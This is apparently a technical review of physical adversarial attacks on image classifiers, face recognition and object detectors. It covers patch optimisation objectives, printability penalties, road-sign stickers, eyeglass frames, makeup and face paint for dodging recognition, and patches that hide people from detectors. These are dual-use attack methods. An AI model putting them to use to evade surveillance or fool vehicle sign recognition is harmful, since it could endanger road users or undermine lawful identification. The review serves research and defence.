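The best perturbation therefore aligns with the average of Aₜᵀw, not with w itself. If raising a pixel helps the attack under some conditions and hurts it under others, the effects cancel and changing that pixel does little. This cancels most of a fine chessboard pattern but not most of a coarse one.

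Athalye and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. The simulated conditions included rescaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, changes in brightness, and noise. On new random views of the altered photographs, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4 percent of the time and the correct label 0.9 percent of the time. On such views of the original photographs, it gave the correct label 70 percent of the time.

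For a solid object, the attacker controls the surface colours, and the transformation is the rendering of the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so gradients are easy to compute. In simulation, the attack succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average across 200 combinations of object and target label, though the rate was much lower for some combinations.

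The researchers then had two objects 3D-printed in colour. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It had labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. The attack was less successful on a baseball with "espresso" as its target, where 59 photographs were labelled espresso and 10 were labelled correctly. Many of the other errors were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The researchers took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving them, so 82 percent is not an estimate for any defined range of conditions.

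The method does not guarantee that a pattern will work outside the conditions the attacker simulates. For the turtle, the farthest simulated camera position was only a fifth farther away than the nearest. A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally has to be more visible. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* gives the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation can survive.

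*AdvScene* (2026) describes expectation over transformations as still the usual tool for making physical attacks robust. Biton and colleagues tried to avoid simulation by projecting a pattern onto the real object, recording the result with a camera, updating the pattern, and repeating, so that real colour errors and lighting affect every step of the optimisation. In one test, the detector found a cup with full confidence when the patch was a printed sticker but missed it when the patch was projected. The method needs a stationary object, a suitable surface, and a clear line of sight for the projector.

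### The adversarial patch

The turtle's surface was meant to still look like a turtle's. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped that requirement and computed a conspicuous sticker that an attacker could place in any scene.

They defined a patch operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling, to the patch p and pastes the result into image x at location l. The best patch for a target label ŷ is then

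p̂ = arg max over p of E over x, t, l [ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Training an adversarial patch extends expectation over transformations by also averaging over images and locations. Averaging over images stops the patch from relying on a particular background, much as with a universal perturbation, and averaging over locations means the attacker doesn't have to place it precisely. Someone could compute a patch once and share it with people who know nothing about the model or how the patch was made.

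The target label in the main experiments was "toaster". Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed one patch on all five together and others on single models. To test transfer, they computed a patch on four models and tried it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. For each patch size, they inserted the patch at random locations in 400 random test images.

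The computed patches were far more effective than the toaster picture, so a visible toaster doesn't fully explain their effect. But to work on an unfamiliar model in any scene, a patch had to cover much more of the image than an attack needs to alter when it targets a single known image and model.

In the best-known demonstration, the researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 classified the photo as a banana with 97 percent confidence. After they put the patch on the table as a printed sticker, VGG16 classified the scene as a toaster with 99 percent confidence. The demonstration covered only one scene, and the attack was white-box because the researchers had used VGG16, among other models, to compute the patch.

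The patch worked much less well on Demitasse, a third-party image recognition app for phones. It transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that the printing might be the cause, because they hadn't restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce. The app also used a model they had never seen, so their test can't separate the two possible causes.

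### Whether patches work by being salient

Brown and colleagues also argued that a patch works by being much more salient to the network than any real object. Salience matters because an ImageNet photograph has one correct label even if it shows several things, so a classifier has to learn which item stands out most. The weak performance of the toaster picture fits this explanation. They expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster where the patch is and handle the rest of the image normally.

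Detectors turned out to be more vulnerable than that. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that made the YOLOv3 detector miss nearly every object in an image, including objects far from the patch. The researchers computed it to suppress detections, so it didn't directly test what a toaster patch would do, but it shows that a patch can do harm without competing for a single label.

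Other evidence fits the salience account better, at least for some networks. The defence in *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image. A patch can therefore affect only a few features, and it has to push them to abnormally high values to change the label. The defence finds and masks these values. In most classifiers, each feature depends on a larger area, so a patch can affect more features.

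Saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer, can help find adversarial patches, but not reliably. *Jujutsu* (2021) uses them for this purpose but acknowledges that an attacker can compute a patch that doesn't stand out on the map. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) had already demonstrated patches that covered about 8 percent of the image and both changed the label and misled the map. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that real objects can also score highly on these maps.

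High salience therefore seems common among patches that nobody has tried to hide, but not necessary for a patch to work. A defender of the original claim could argue that the maps measure salience poorly. But if "salient" only means "having the most effect on the answer", every successful patch is salient by definition and the claim explains very little.

### Printability and smoothness penalties

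Researchers often add two penalties to the objective so that a pattern will survive printing and photography. Both come from work on adversarial eyeglass frames for fooling face recognition. The first, the non-printability score, concerns colour:

NPS = Σ over colours c in the pattern of [ Π over printable colours q of |c − q| ]

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the colours on a list of printable ones. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches one on the list, and large if it is far from all of them. The score is the sum of these products, so minimising it moves the pattern towards colours that the printer will reproduce roughly as intended.

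The second penalty, total variation, concerns smoothness:

TV = Σ over i, j of √[ (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a patch of one colour scores zero and a fine chessboard scores very high. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, explain that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. An attack that depends on such differences would lose its effect, so the penalty steers the optimisation away from them.

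The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the attack loss and the penalties, which limits the patterns available. The penalties can have little effect on the attack's strength. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) attacked a person detector and found that the smoothness penalty made almost no difference to how well their patches worked digitally. Leaving out the printability score even made a standard patch weaker. This is odd, because removing a constraint should help a digital attack. It may be chance, since they compared only one patch of each kind.

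A fixed list of printable colours works only if the printer is consistent. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so instead of using a list, they treated colour error as another random transformation, scaling each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Neither approach accounts for differences in how cameras process the raw signal. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites research in which these differences strongly affected whether an attack was stable.

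### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, doubted that simulated conditions capture everything that happens to a real object. They averaged over actual photographs of a stop sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, as well as over synthetic changes:

min over δ of λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E over i [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

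J is the classifier's loss for the target label y*, and xᵢ is one of the photographs. The mask M limits the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't alter the background. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each photograph.

The researchers built two classifiers to attack. One recognised 17 types of US road sign with 91 percent accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with US stop signs added, reached 95.7 percent. They then tested the printed stickers in two stages. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised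 an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

Black and white stickers made the first classifier classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8 percent of the drive-by frames. New stickers made the second classifier label it "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5 percent of the frames. Stickers arranged to look like graffiti worked on the first classifier from 10 positions. A full-size printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign, placed over the real one, succeeded in every stationary and drive-by image.

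Some of these successes were narrow. From one position, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers had also cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it. When they made the cropping partly random, the stickers produced the target label 70 percent of the time on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second. The stickers still caused some kind of misclassification in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively.

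The attack also required full access to the classifier, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether a black-box attack would work. A car's vision system has to find the sign before it can read it, so success on a cropped image is weak evidence that the attack would work on commercial vehicles.

### Distance and scale

A printed patch can quickly lose its effect on detectors as the camera moves away. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches worn by people were especially effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. *DOEPatch* (2023) compared several patches, using 100 images of each at every distance range, and all of them failed at 8 to 10 metres.

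*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a larger comparison that used 540 frames shot on a phone, found a more gradual decline in the attack's effect. The attacked detector's average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises, recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack.

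A printed patch may not work at all when it is filmed from the air. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports drone flights over printed patches, including one four feet square on the roof of a Jeep. The researchers had expected the attack to fail above some altitude, but they found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

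Bagley and colleagues designed a method specifically to handle changes of scale. It divides the patch into superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and gives each cluster a single colour. The optimisation adjusts the boundaries between clusters as it runs. The finished patch has little fine detail that would blur at a distance.

The superpixel patches were first tested on digital images of people, with full access to the YOLOv2 detector. A patch of random noise left average precision at 92.2 percent. A standard patch from 2019 reduced it to 25.0 percent, and the best superpixel patch reduced it to 16.3 percent. Clustering a patch only after optimisation gave no benefit. The improvement didn't carry over to every detector. On YOLOv5s, which wasn't used to compute the patches, the superpixel patch left average precision at 44.2 percent, compared with 33.3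 percent for the standard one.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues put life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory and showed each patch on a screen in front of the cut-outs, so that every patch appeared in the same place. At most distances between 2 and 9 metres, the superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than the standard patch did. However, the results were erratic, with large spikes, and all the patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved back. The team also tried the patches physically on detectors they hadn't used to compute them, but judged the results too poor to report.

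## Patterns against face recognition

An attacker can compute a pattern that lowers a road-sign classifier's score for "stop". A face recognition system usually compares embeddings instead of computing a score for each person, so the attacker has to change the result of the comparison.

### The two objectives

Let f be the network that turns a face into an embedding, x a picture of the attacker and δ the pattern. To dodge recognition, the attacker lowers the similarity to their own stored photograph:

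minimise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(x_own) )

To impersonate someone, the attacker raises the similarity to that person's stored photograph:

maximise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(x_other) )

To dodge recognition, the attacker must push the similarity below the system's threshold, or above it to impersonate someone. In a physical attack, the attacker can change only the eyeglasses, hat or painted skin that carries the pattern, and usually averages the objective over simulated positions and lighting, as with any printed pattern.

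Some researchers use distances instead. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, scale each embedding to length 1 and take the squared distance between the two. For vectors of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so a larger distance always means a lower similarity, and the objectives are equivalent.

A large drop in similarity may not prevent a match, because the similarity can still be above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a clear photograph of a woman has a similarity of 0.78 to her stored picture. If she wears a pattern that lowers the similarity by 0.33, to 0.45, the system still matches her. With a grainy image from a corridor camera, the similarity might have started at 0.60, and the same drop would have left it at 0.27, below the threshold.

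### Why success at one goal doesn't ensure the other

A classifier with a fixed list of people gives the highest probability to only one of them. If that person is the target, it isn't the attacker, so every successful impersonation is also a successful dodge. A system that compares embeddings checks each stored face separately, so one picture can match both the attacker and the target.

Suppose the embeddings of the attacker and the target are at right angles, with a similarity of 0. For any altered picture with embedding a,

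cos²(a, own) + cos²(a, other) ≤ 1

An embedding halfway between the attacker's and the target's has a similarity of 0.71 to both. If the threshold is 0.35, the system matches the picture to both people. In this example, impersonation guarantees dodging only when the threshold is above 0.71.

Zhou and colleagues found that a picture altered to impersonate someone else can still match the attacker. They computed impersonation perturbations on a surrogate model, with a budget of 10/255, and tested them on other models, where impersonation succeeded 25.6 percent of the time on average. The same pictures avoided being recognized as the attacker only 2.2 percent of the time on one of these models and 18.2 percent on another, compared with 99.2 percent on the surrogate. The researchers then removed the smallest changes from each perturbation and used the freed pixels for dodging. This raised the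 two lower dodging rates to 5.4 and 32.5 percent without reducing impersonation, but most of the pictures still matched the attacker.

Dodging doesn't ensure impersonation either, because an embedding can move away from the attacker's stored face without coming close to anyone else's. Matching nobody is better for someone who wants privacy. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for concealing identity, makes matching nobody a formal requirement, since a false match could implicate another person.

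### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They targeted classifiers that choose from a fixed list of people, so they raised or lowered class probabilities instead of similarities. They had full access to all three networks. One recognised 2,622 celebrities. They trained the other two to recognise 10 and 143 people, with three of the researchers in each group, because a classifier always misidentifies people it wasn't trained on and so can't be used to test dodging.

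When the researchers could alter every pixel of a face in the image file, dodging and impersonation both succeeded every time, with an average change of only 1.7 steps on the scale of 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, so changes that faint had little chance of surviving.

They therefore confined the pattern to the frames, which covered about 6.5 percent of the image, and allowed much larger changes there. They optimised a single pattern to work on many photographs of the wearer, moving and tilting the frames slightly at each step. The optimisation also included the smoothness and printability penalties described earlier. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

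The three researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose. They tested each attack on 30 to 50 photographs. For five of the six combinations of wearer and network, dodging succeeded in at least 97 percent of the photographs.

In the sixth, the standard frames never worked. The wearer was the only person with glasses in the smaller network's training photographs, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10 percent of the image, raised his success rate to 80 percent.

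Impersonation was much less consistent. The success rate was 100 percent for two randomly assigned targets, about 88 percent for two more, and 16 percent for the last two. When a match also had to exceed a confidence threshold, a male researcher's success rate at impersonating the actress Milla Jovovich fell from 87.9 to 48.5 percent, and both of the 16 percent rates fell to zero. The test had only three wearers and six targets, too few to show how often impersonation would succeed in general. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) later used a generative network to design the frames and reported average impersonation success of about 70 percent, compared with 31 percent for the older method.

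### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked an embedding directly. They computed a rectangular paper sticker that, worn on the front of a hat, lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photograph under ArcFace, to which they had full access. A sticker bends around the hat and tilts with it, so they simulated both during optimisation. They included a smoothness penalty but left out a printability score, which had made no difference in their experiments.

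The attack worked better the closer the sticker was to the eyes. The finished patterns often looked like raised eyebrows, and the researchers suggested that the optimisation was producing a feature that is very important for recognition.

They tested ten people aged 5 to 36, each with a different sticker, in full-face photographs with even lighting. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

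Komkov and Petiushko reported similarity scores rather than a success rate because reasonable thresholds for ArcFace ranged from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches an operator would accept. With the sticker on, nine of the ten people scored 0.2 or lower, so they would have escaped recognition at any threshold in that range.

For almost everyone, the most similar of 1,000 strangers was then a closer match than the person's own photograph. The attack wasn't optimized for this result, which counts as impersonation only if the stranger's similarity also passes the threshold. The researchers also tested photographs of four of the people with their heads turned or tilted, or under different lighting, and concluded that one sticker could work in varied conditions.

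### Makeup

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) uses only cosmetics in everyday colours, because airport staff can ask travellers to remove hats and glasses, and a brightly patterned accessory may draw attention.

The researchers designed the makeup on FaceNet, an older recognition model, and used ArcFace as the target. They used FaceNet's gradients to find which parts of a person's face contributed most to recognition, then applied cosmetics to those areas of a photograph with a virtual makeup program. They repeated both steps until FaceNet no longer recognised the person, and a makeup artist copied the result onto the real face. The method doesn't require querying the target model or any other access to it.

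Twenty people aged 20 to 28, half of them women, walked down a corridor past two cameras. Each did so with no makeup, with the computed makeup, and with random makeup. ArcFace compared them with two frontal photographs of each person on file. These are the shares of frames with a detected face in which it recognised the right person:

| | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
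| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The random makeup was slightly more intense on average than the computed makeup, so the amount of makeup doesn't explain the difference. The system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. At a recognition rate of 1.22 percent, a walk that produced 100 usable frames would yield about one recognised frame.

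But the system failed to recognise even bare faces in more than half the frames, so many of the walkers' similarity scores must have been near or below the threshold before anyone applied makeup. Each condition was also a single walk, and the results for random makeup varied widely. One woman's recognition rate fell from 34.7 to 4.4 percent with random makeup, while the system recognised three other participants more often with it than with bare faces. The effect of the computed makeup is far too large for this variation to explain, though it might be smaller in clearer images.

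In the digital test, the makeup designed on FaceNet hid all 20 people from ArcFace as well. Zhou and colleagues' perturbations transferred much less well, but they were faint and aimed at impersonation, whereas makeup can strongly change large areas of the face. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face recognition systems, concludes that accurate knowledge of the target system's architecture is significantly more useful to a black-box attacker than knowledge of its training data.

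### Face paint

Both the hat stickers and the makeup had to be designed separately for each wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern that would work on any face and that people could paint by hand. They tested it on ten recognition models and 20 people, making the study one of the larger physical ones of its kind.

They considered only stripes and chevrons, described by a few numbers for colour, width and angle. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the image. Software overlaid the pattern at 40 percent opacity on photographs of 1,680 people and measured the cosine similarity between each painted face and a reference for the same person. It then adjusted the pattern's numbers to lower the average similarity. The researchers did this for four of the models, with ten random starting patterns for each. In some runs,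 they restricted the colours to a fixed palette.

The search often missed the best pattern. With free colours, the best chevrons computed on IResNet50, a convolutional network, reduced IResNet50's accuracy to 64.4 percent, but chevrons computed on a different model, TransFace, reduced it to 53.0 percent. Both searches covered the same set of possible patterns, so the search on IResNet50 must have missed the best one. The patterns transferred well between models, but a better search might find stronger ones.

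A flat overlay doesn't follow the shape of a face, so the researchers used GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to make more realistic test images. They gave it a photograph, a pattern and a rough overlay, and had it produce a picture of the person wearing the paint. They made these pictures from 92 photographs of 32 people. To check that redrawing alone didn't change people's identities, they also had it regenerate the photographs without any pattern. Every recognition model still matched at least 98 percent of the pairs that showed the same person.

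In the painted pictures, the best pattern, a chevron design computed on TransFace, reduced the average accuracy of the ten models to 26.2 percent. Two random patterns left it at 88.0 and 85.6 percent.

The researchers then painted 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds, which took 5 to 10 minutes per pattern. They photographed each person in five poses and at two distances, with no paint, a random pattern, and two computed patterns. People who normally wore glasses posed both with and without them. This gave 1,120 photographs. The table compares average accuracy across the ten models in the generated pictures and on real faces:

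| Pattern | Generated pictures | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best striped pattern with restricted colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Best pattern overall | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, the best pattern prevented about one match in five, and the random paint about one in twenty. In the generated pictures, the three patterns ranked in the same order but appeared much stronger than they were. The random paint also appeared too strong, so part of the error probably comes from how the generator rendered paint in general.

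Imprecise painting is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When the researchers made small digital changes to the colours, widths and angles of their patterns, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point and never by more than about four.

A more likely explanation is that the real photographs were easy to recognise. The researchers took high-quality pictures of each person on the same day, in consistent lighting, and set the thresholds using unpainted photographs from the same session. The paint lowered typical similarities substantially, but often not enough to bring them below the threshold, as with the woman whose similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.45. In the corridor study, by contrast, the cameras had already lowered similarities much of the way to the threshold.

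Several volunteers said that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they were wearing a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use strict thresholds because a false match can have serious consequences. They also expect the paint to work better against searches of very large databases, where people are harder to tell apart. Both ideas are plausible, but the volunteers' reports were informal and the study didn't test a large database search.

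### Convolutional networks and transformers

Seven of the ten models were convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbouring areas of an image and combine the results. The other three were transformers, which divide the image into pieces and learn how strongly each should influence the others. The table gives the accuracy of each model. "Best pattern" refers to the chevrons computed on TransFace.

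| Model | Type | Training faces | Best pattern, generated pictures | Random pattern, real faces | Best pattern, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | Glint360K | 16.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | Glint360K | 31.0% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | Glint360K | 11.7% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| FaceNet | Convolutional | CASIA-WebFace | 3.5% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
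| FaceNet | Convolutional | VGGFace2 | 16.2% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | IDiff-Face (synthetic) | 36.5% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | SFace (synthetic) | 4.1% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | MS-Celeb-1M | 48.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | Transformer | Glint360K | 49.7% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | Webface260M | 44.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

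The transformers averaged 93.1 percent on real faces with the best pattern, and the convolutional networks averaged 74.7 percent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust.

The real faces are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the averages, because the models also differ in their training data. Among the four models trained on the same dataset, Glint360K, the transformer did better than IResNet50 but worse than IResNet18 and IResNet100. The four models with the lowest accuracy were all convolutional, but none was trained on Glint360K, and two were trained on synthetic faces. Training data may therefore account for much of the difference.

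The generated pictures support the researchers' conclusion better. TransFace was 49.7 percent accurate on them, while the three convolutional networks trained on the same data scored between 11.7 and 31.0 percent. TransFace did better even though the pattern was computed on it, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

But a model's accuracy on the generated pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on real faces. IResNet100 had the third-lowest accuracy on the generated pictures and the second-highest on painted people. Transformers look harder to fool, though a fairer test would compare several models of each type trained on the same faces.

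### Hiding from the face detector

All these patterns leave the face visible to the system and interfere with the comparison. An attack on the face detector is meant to prevent the comparison altogether. It doesn't depend on who the wearer is or which photographs are on file, so a single pattern could in principle hide anyone.

Early attempts were conspicuous and relied more on observation than computation. Sharif and colleagues describe how an artist named Harvey studied the Viola–Jones detector, then the most widely used, and designed makeup and hairstyles to evade it. They also cite glasses that shine near-infrared light into the camera.

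Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, computed a patch instead. They pasted it digitally onto the upper part of each face, where it covered about a quarter of the face's area, and adjusted it to lower the detector's confidence S in every candidate box that closely fitted a real face:

maximise over the patch: −(1/N) Σᵢ log Sᵢ

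On the easiest part of a standard test set, the detector found 73.4 percent of unaltered faces when it accepted only boxes with at least 99 percent confidence. A patch of random noise reduced this to 54.9 percent, mostly, it seems, by covering part of the face. The computed patch reduced it to 2.7 percent.

The patch came to look like a face whether the researchers started from random noise or from a picture of a lemon, a bottle or a parachute. The detector often reported the patch as a face, so only 2.7 percent of its reported faces were real, down from 99.0 percent.

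Pasting in an ordinary picture of a face seems to partially fool the detector, although Yang and colleagues say it doesn't. With three such pictures, the detector in their tests found only 30 to 40 percent of the real faces, fewer than with random noise. Looking like a face seems to help a patch, but optimising it helps much more.

A patch that the detector reports as a face still alerts the system, which is a problem for anyone trying to hide. The researchers therefore computed other versions that lowered the detector's confidence in every box that scored above a threshold, including any around the patch. These hid real faces without adding false ones. But the patches were pasted into image files, so the results don't show how well a printed version would work.

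### Cloaks for published photographs

People can't edit what a surveillance camera records, but they can edit their own photographs before posting them. Fawkes and LowKey, two cloaking tools released in 2020 and 2021, add a small perturbation to each picture. If a company collects the pictures to train or stock a recogniser, the system learns a distorted version of the person's face. The aim is that it will then fail to recognise an ordinary photograph of them:

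cos( f(x_new), f(x_posted + δ) ) < threshold

This attack has the same objective as dodging, but the pattern is in the picture on file, so the person in front of the camera doesn't have to wear one.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this gives a false sense of security. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. A user chooses δ once, when posting the picture, and can't change it in a copy that a company has already made. The inequality has to hold for every recogniser later applied to that copy, so the company needs only one that identifies the user despite the cloak.

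The company could train a model to resist a known cloak, much as in adversarial training, or it could wait for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey and found that better recognition models would defeat the protection on pictures a company had already collected, even if the company didn't know about the cloaks. They reject the idea of an arms race, in which users would answer each new recogniser with a better cloak, because a better cloak protects only pictures that haven't been posted yet. Glaze, a cloak that artists use against image generators, also has to work on models that don't exist when the artist publishes the picture.

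Temporary protection may still help, for example, someone who is in danger for a few months. It is less useful to someone who wants to stay unrecognisable for years, because a single successful match can attach a name to an old picture.

The same argument applies to recordings of people wearing physical patterns. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest face paint for protests, but the models in the face-paint study still matched most pairs of photographs. Much identifying information therefore survived the paint, although Wei and colleagues describe physical methods as preventing an identifiable signal from ever being produced. Protesters who later switch to a new pattern can't change the one in existing footage.

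## Patterns against object and person detectors

A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector could in principle work for anyone, like a pattern aimed at a face detector. Hiding the wearer is difficult because the pattern has to change many predictions.

One-stage detectors predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked one called YOLOv2, which divides the picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions for each, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels has 845 candidate boxes. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first find regions that might contain an object and then classify each one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, put the number of regions in Faster R-CNN at about 20,000.

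A detector may propose hundreds of boxes that overlap one object. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that non-maximum suppression makes the attacker's task harder. If a pattern defeats the most confident box, the next most confident one takes its place.

Suppose 100 boxes cover a person and a pattern has a 99 percent chance of suppressing each. If the boxes were suppressed independently, the pattern would suppress all of them only 37 percent of the time. The real chance is higher because neighbouring boxes depend on nearly the same pixels and tend to be suppressed together.

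### Hiding, creating and mislabelling objects

An attacker may want to hide an object, make the detector report one that isn't there, or change an object's label, and each goal needs a different loss function.

For hiding, let oᵢ be the objectness score of box i, the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind. Thys and colleagues lowered the highest of these scores in each picture:

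minimise over P: E [ maxᵢ oᵢ(x, P) ]

Here P is the patch and x is a picture of people with the patch pasted onto them. The average runs over many pictures and over random changes to the patch's size, angle and brightness. Wu and colleagues instead penalised every box whose raw score s was above −1, where a positive score means a detection:

minimise over P: E [ Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

A box scoring 3 adds 16 to this loss, a box scoring 0 adds 1, and a box scoring below −1 adds nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on boxes that the detector might report.

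To create a false object, the attacker chooses a label yₜ and a box Bₜ for the detector to report. Liu and colleagues drew the box around the patch itself and minimised the detector's ordinary training loss L, which covers both position and label:

minimise over P: E [ L(x, P; yₜ, Bₜ) ]

A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place. If O is the set of boxes that cover the object and pᵢ(yₜ) is the probability that box i assigns to the false label, the attacker can use

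minimise over P: E [ −Σ over i in O of log pᵢ(yₜ) ]

An untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the correct label. Thys and colleagues tried this as another way of hiding people, but YOLOv2 tended to give the people a different label. One patch, optimised to lower both the class and objectness scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that wasn't trained to recognise teddy bears.

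### A board held in front of the body

Thys and colleagues designed their patch for a board about 40 centimetres square. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, then repeatedly pasted the patch onto the centre of each person it found and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the detector's scores. Because the detector located the people, nobody had to label the photographs, and an attacker could use footage of the place they wanted to enter.

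YOLOv2 still found 87.1 percent of the people it had detected in the unaltered photographs when a patch of random noise was digitally added over part of their bodies. The patch that lowered only the class score did little better, reducing detection to 77.6 percent. Lowering the product of the class and objectness scores reduced it to 39.3 percent, and lowering objectness alone reduced it to 26.5 percent.

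The researchers also filmed people holding a printed board and reported that it generally worked well, but they gave no success rate. The board had to be in the right position, because the optimisation had always placed the patch at the centre of the body. The patch didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Hiding objects that the patch doesn't touch

A patch can also keep a detector from reporting objects elsewhere in the picture. Liu and colleagues placed a small square in the top left corner of each image. One version, 20 by 20 pixels, had "tv" as its target label, and in their examples Faster R-CNN reported a television in the corner and nothing else. The detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over all object classes) fell from 75.1 to 1.0 percent. A patch computed on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 1.7 percent, and one computed on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's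 from 65.7 to 0.02 percent.

These results exaggerate the threat. Lee and Kolter, in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that Liu and colleagues never restricted the patch to valid colour values, so no screen or printer could reproduce it. They computed patches against YOLOv3 with and without that restriction and measured its mean average precision:

| Patch | Any values | Valid colours only |
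|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 9.2% | 39.6% |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 0.25% | 13.8% |

The patches with valid colours also appeared at random positions and sizes, so the colour restriction may not explain the whole difference between the columns. Lee and Kolter describe their result as a fall from 55.4 percent to single digits, but those two scores come from different confidence thresholds. At the stricter threshold, YOLOv3 scored 40.9 percent without a patch and 7.2 percent with one.

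The two methods differ in their loss. Liu and colleagues told the detector that the patch was the only object in the picture. Lee and Kolter suspect that a detector can satisfy this loss by reporting the patch confidently, with little penalty for continuing to report everything else. They instead raised the ordinary training loss for the real objects, with their true labels y and boxes B:

maximise over P: E [ L(x, P; y, B) ]

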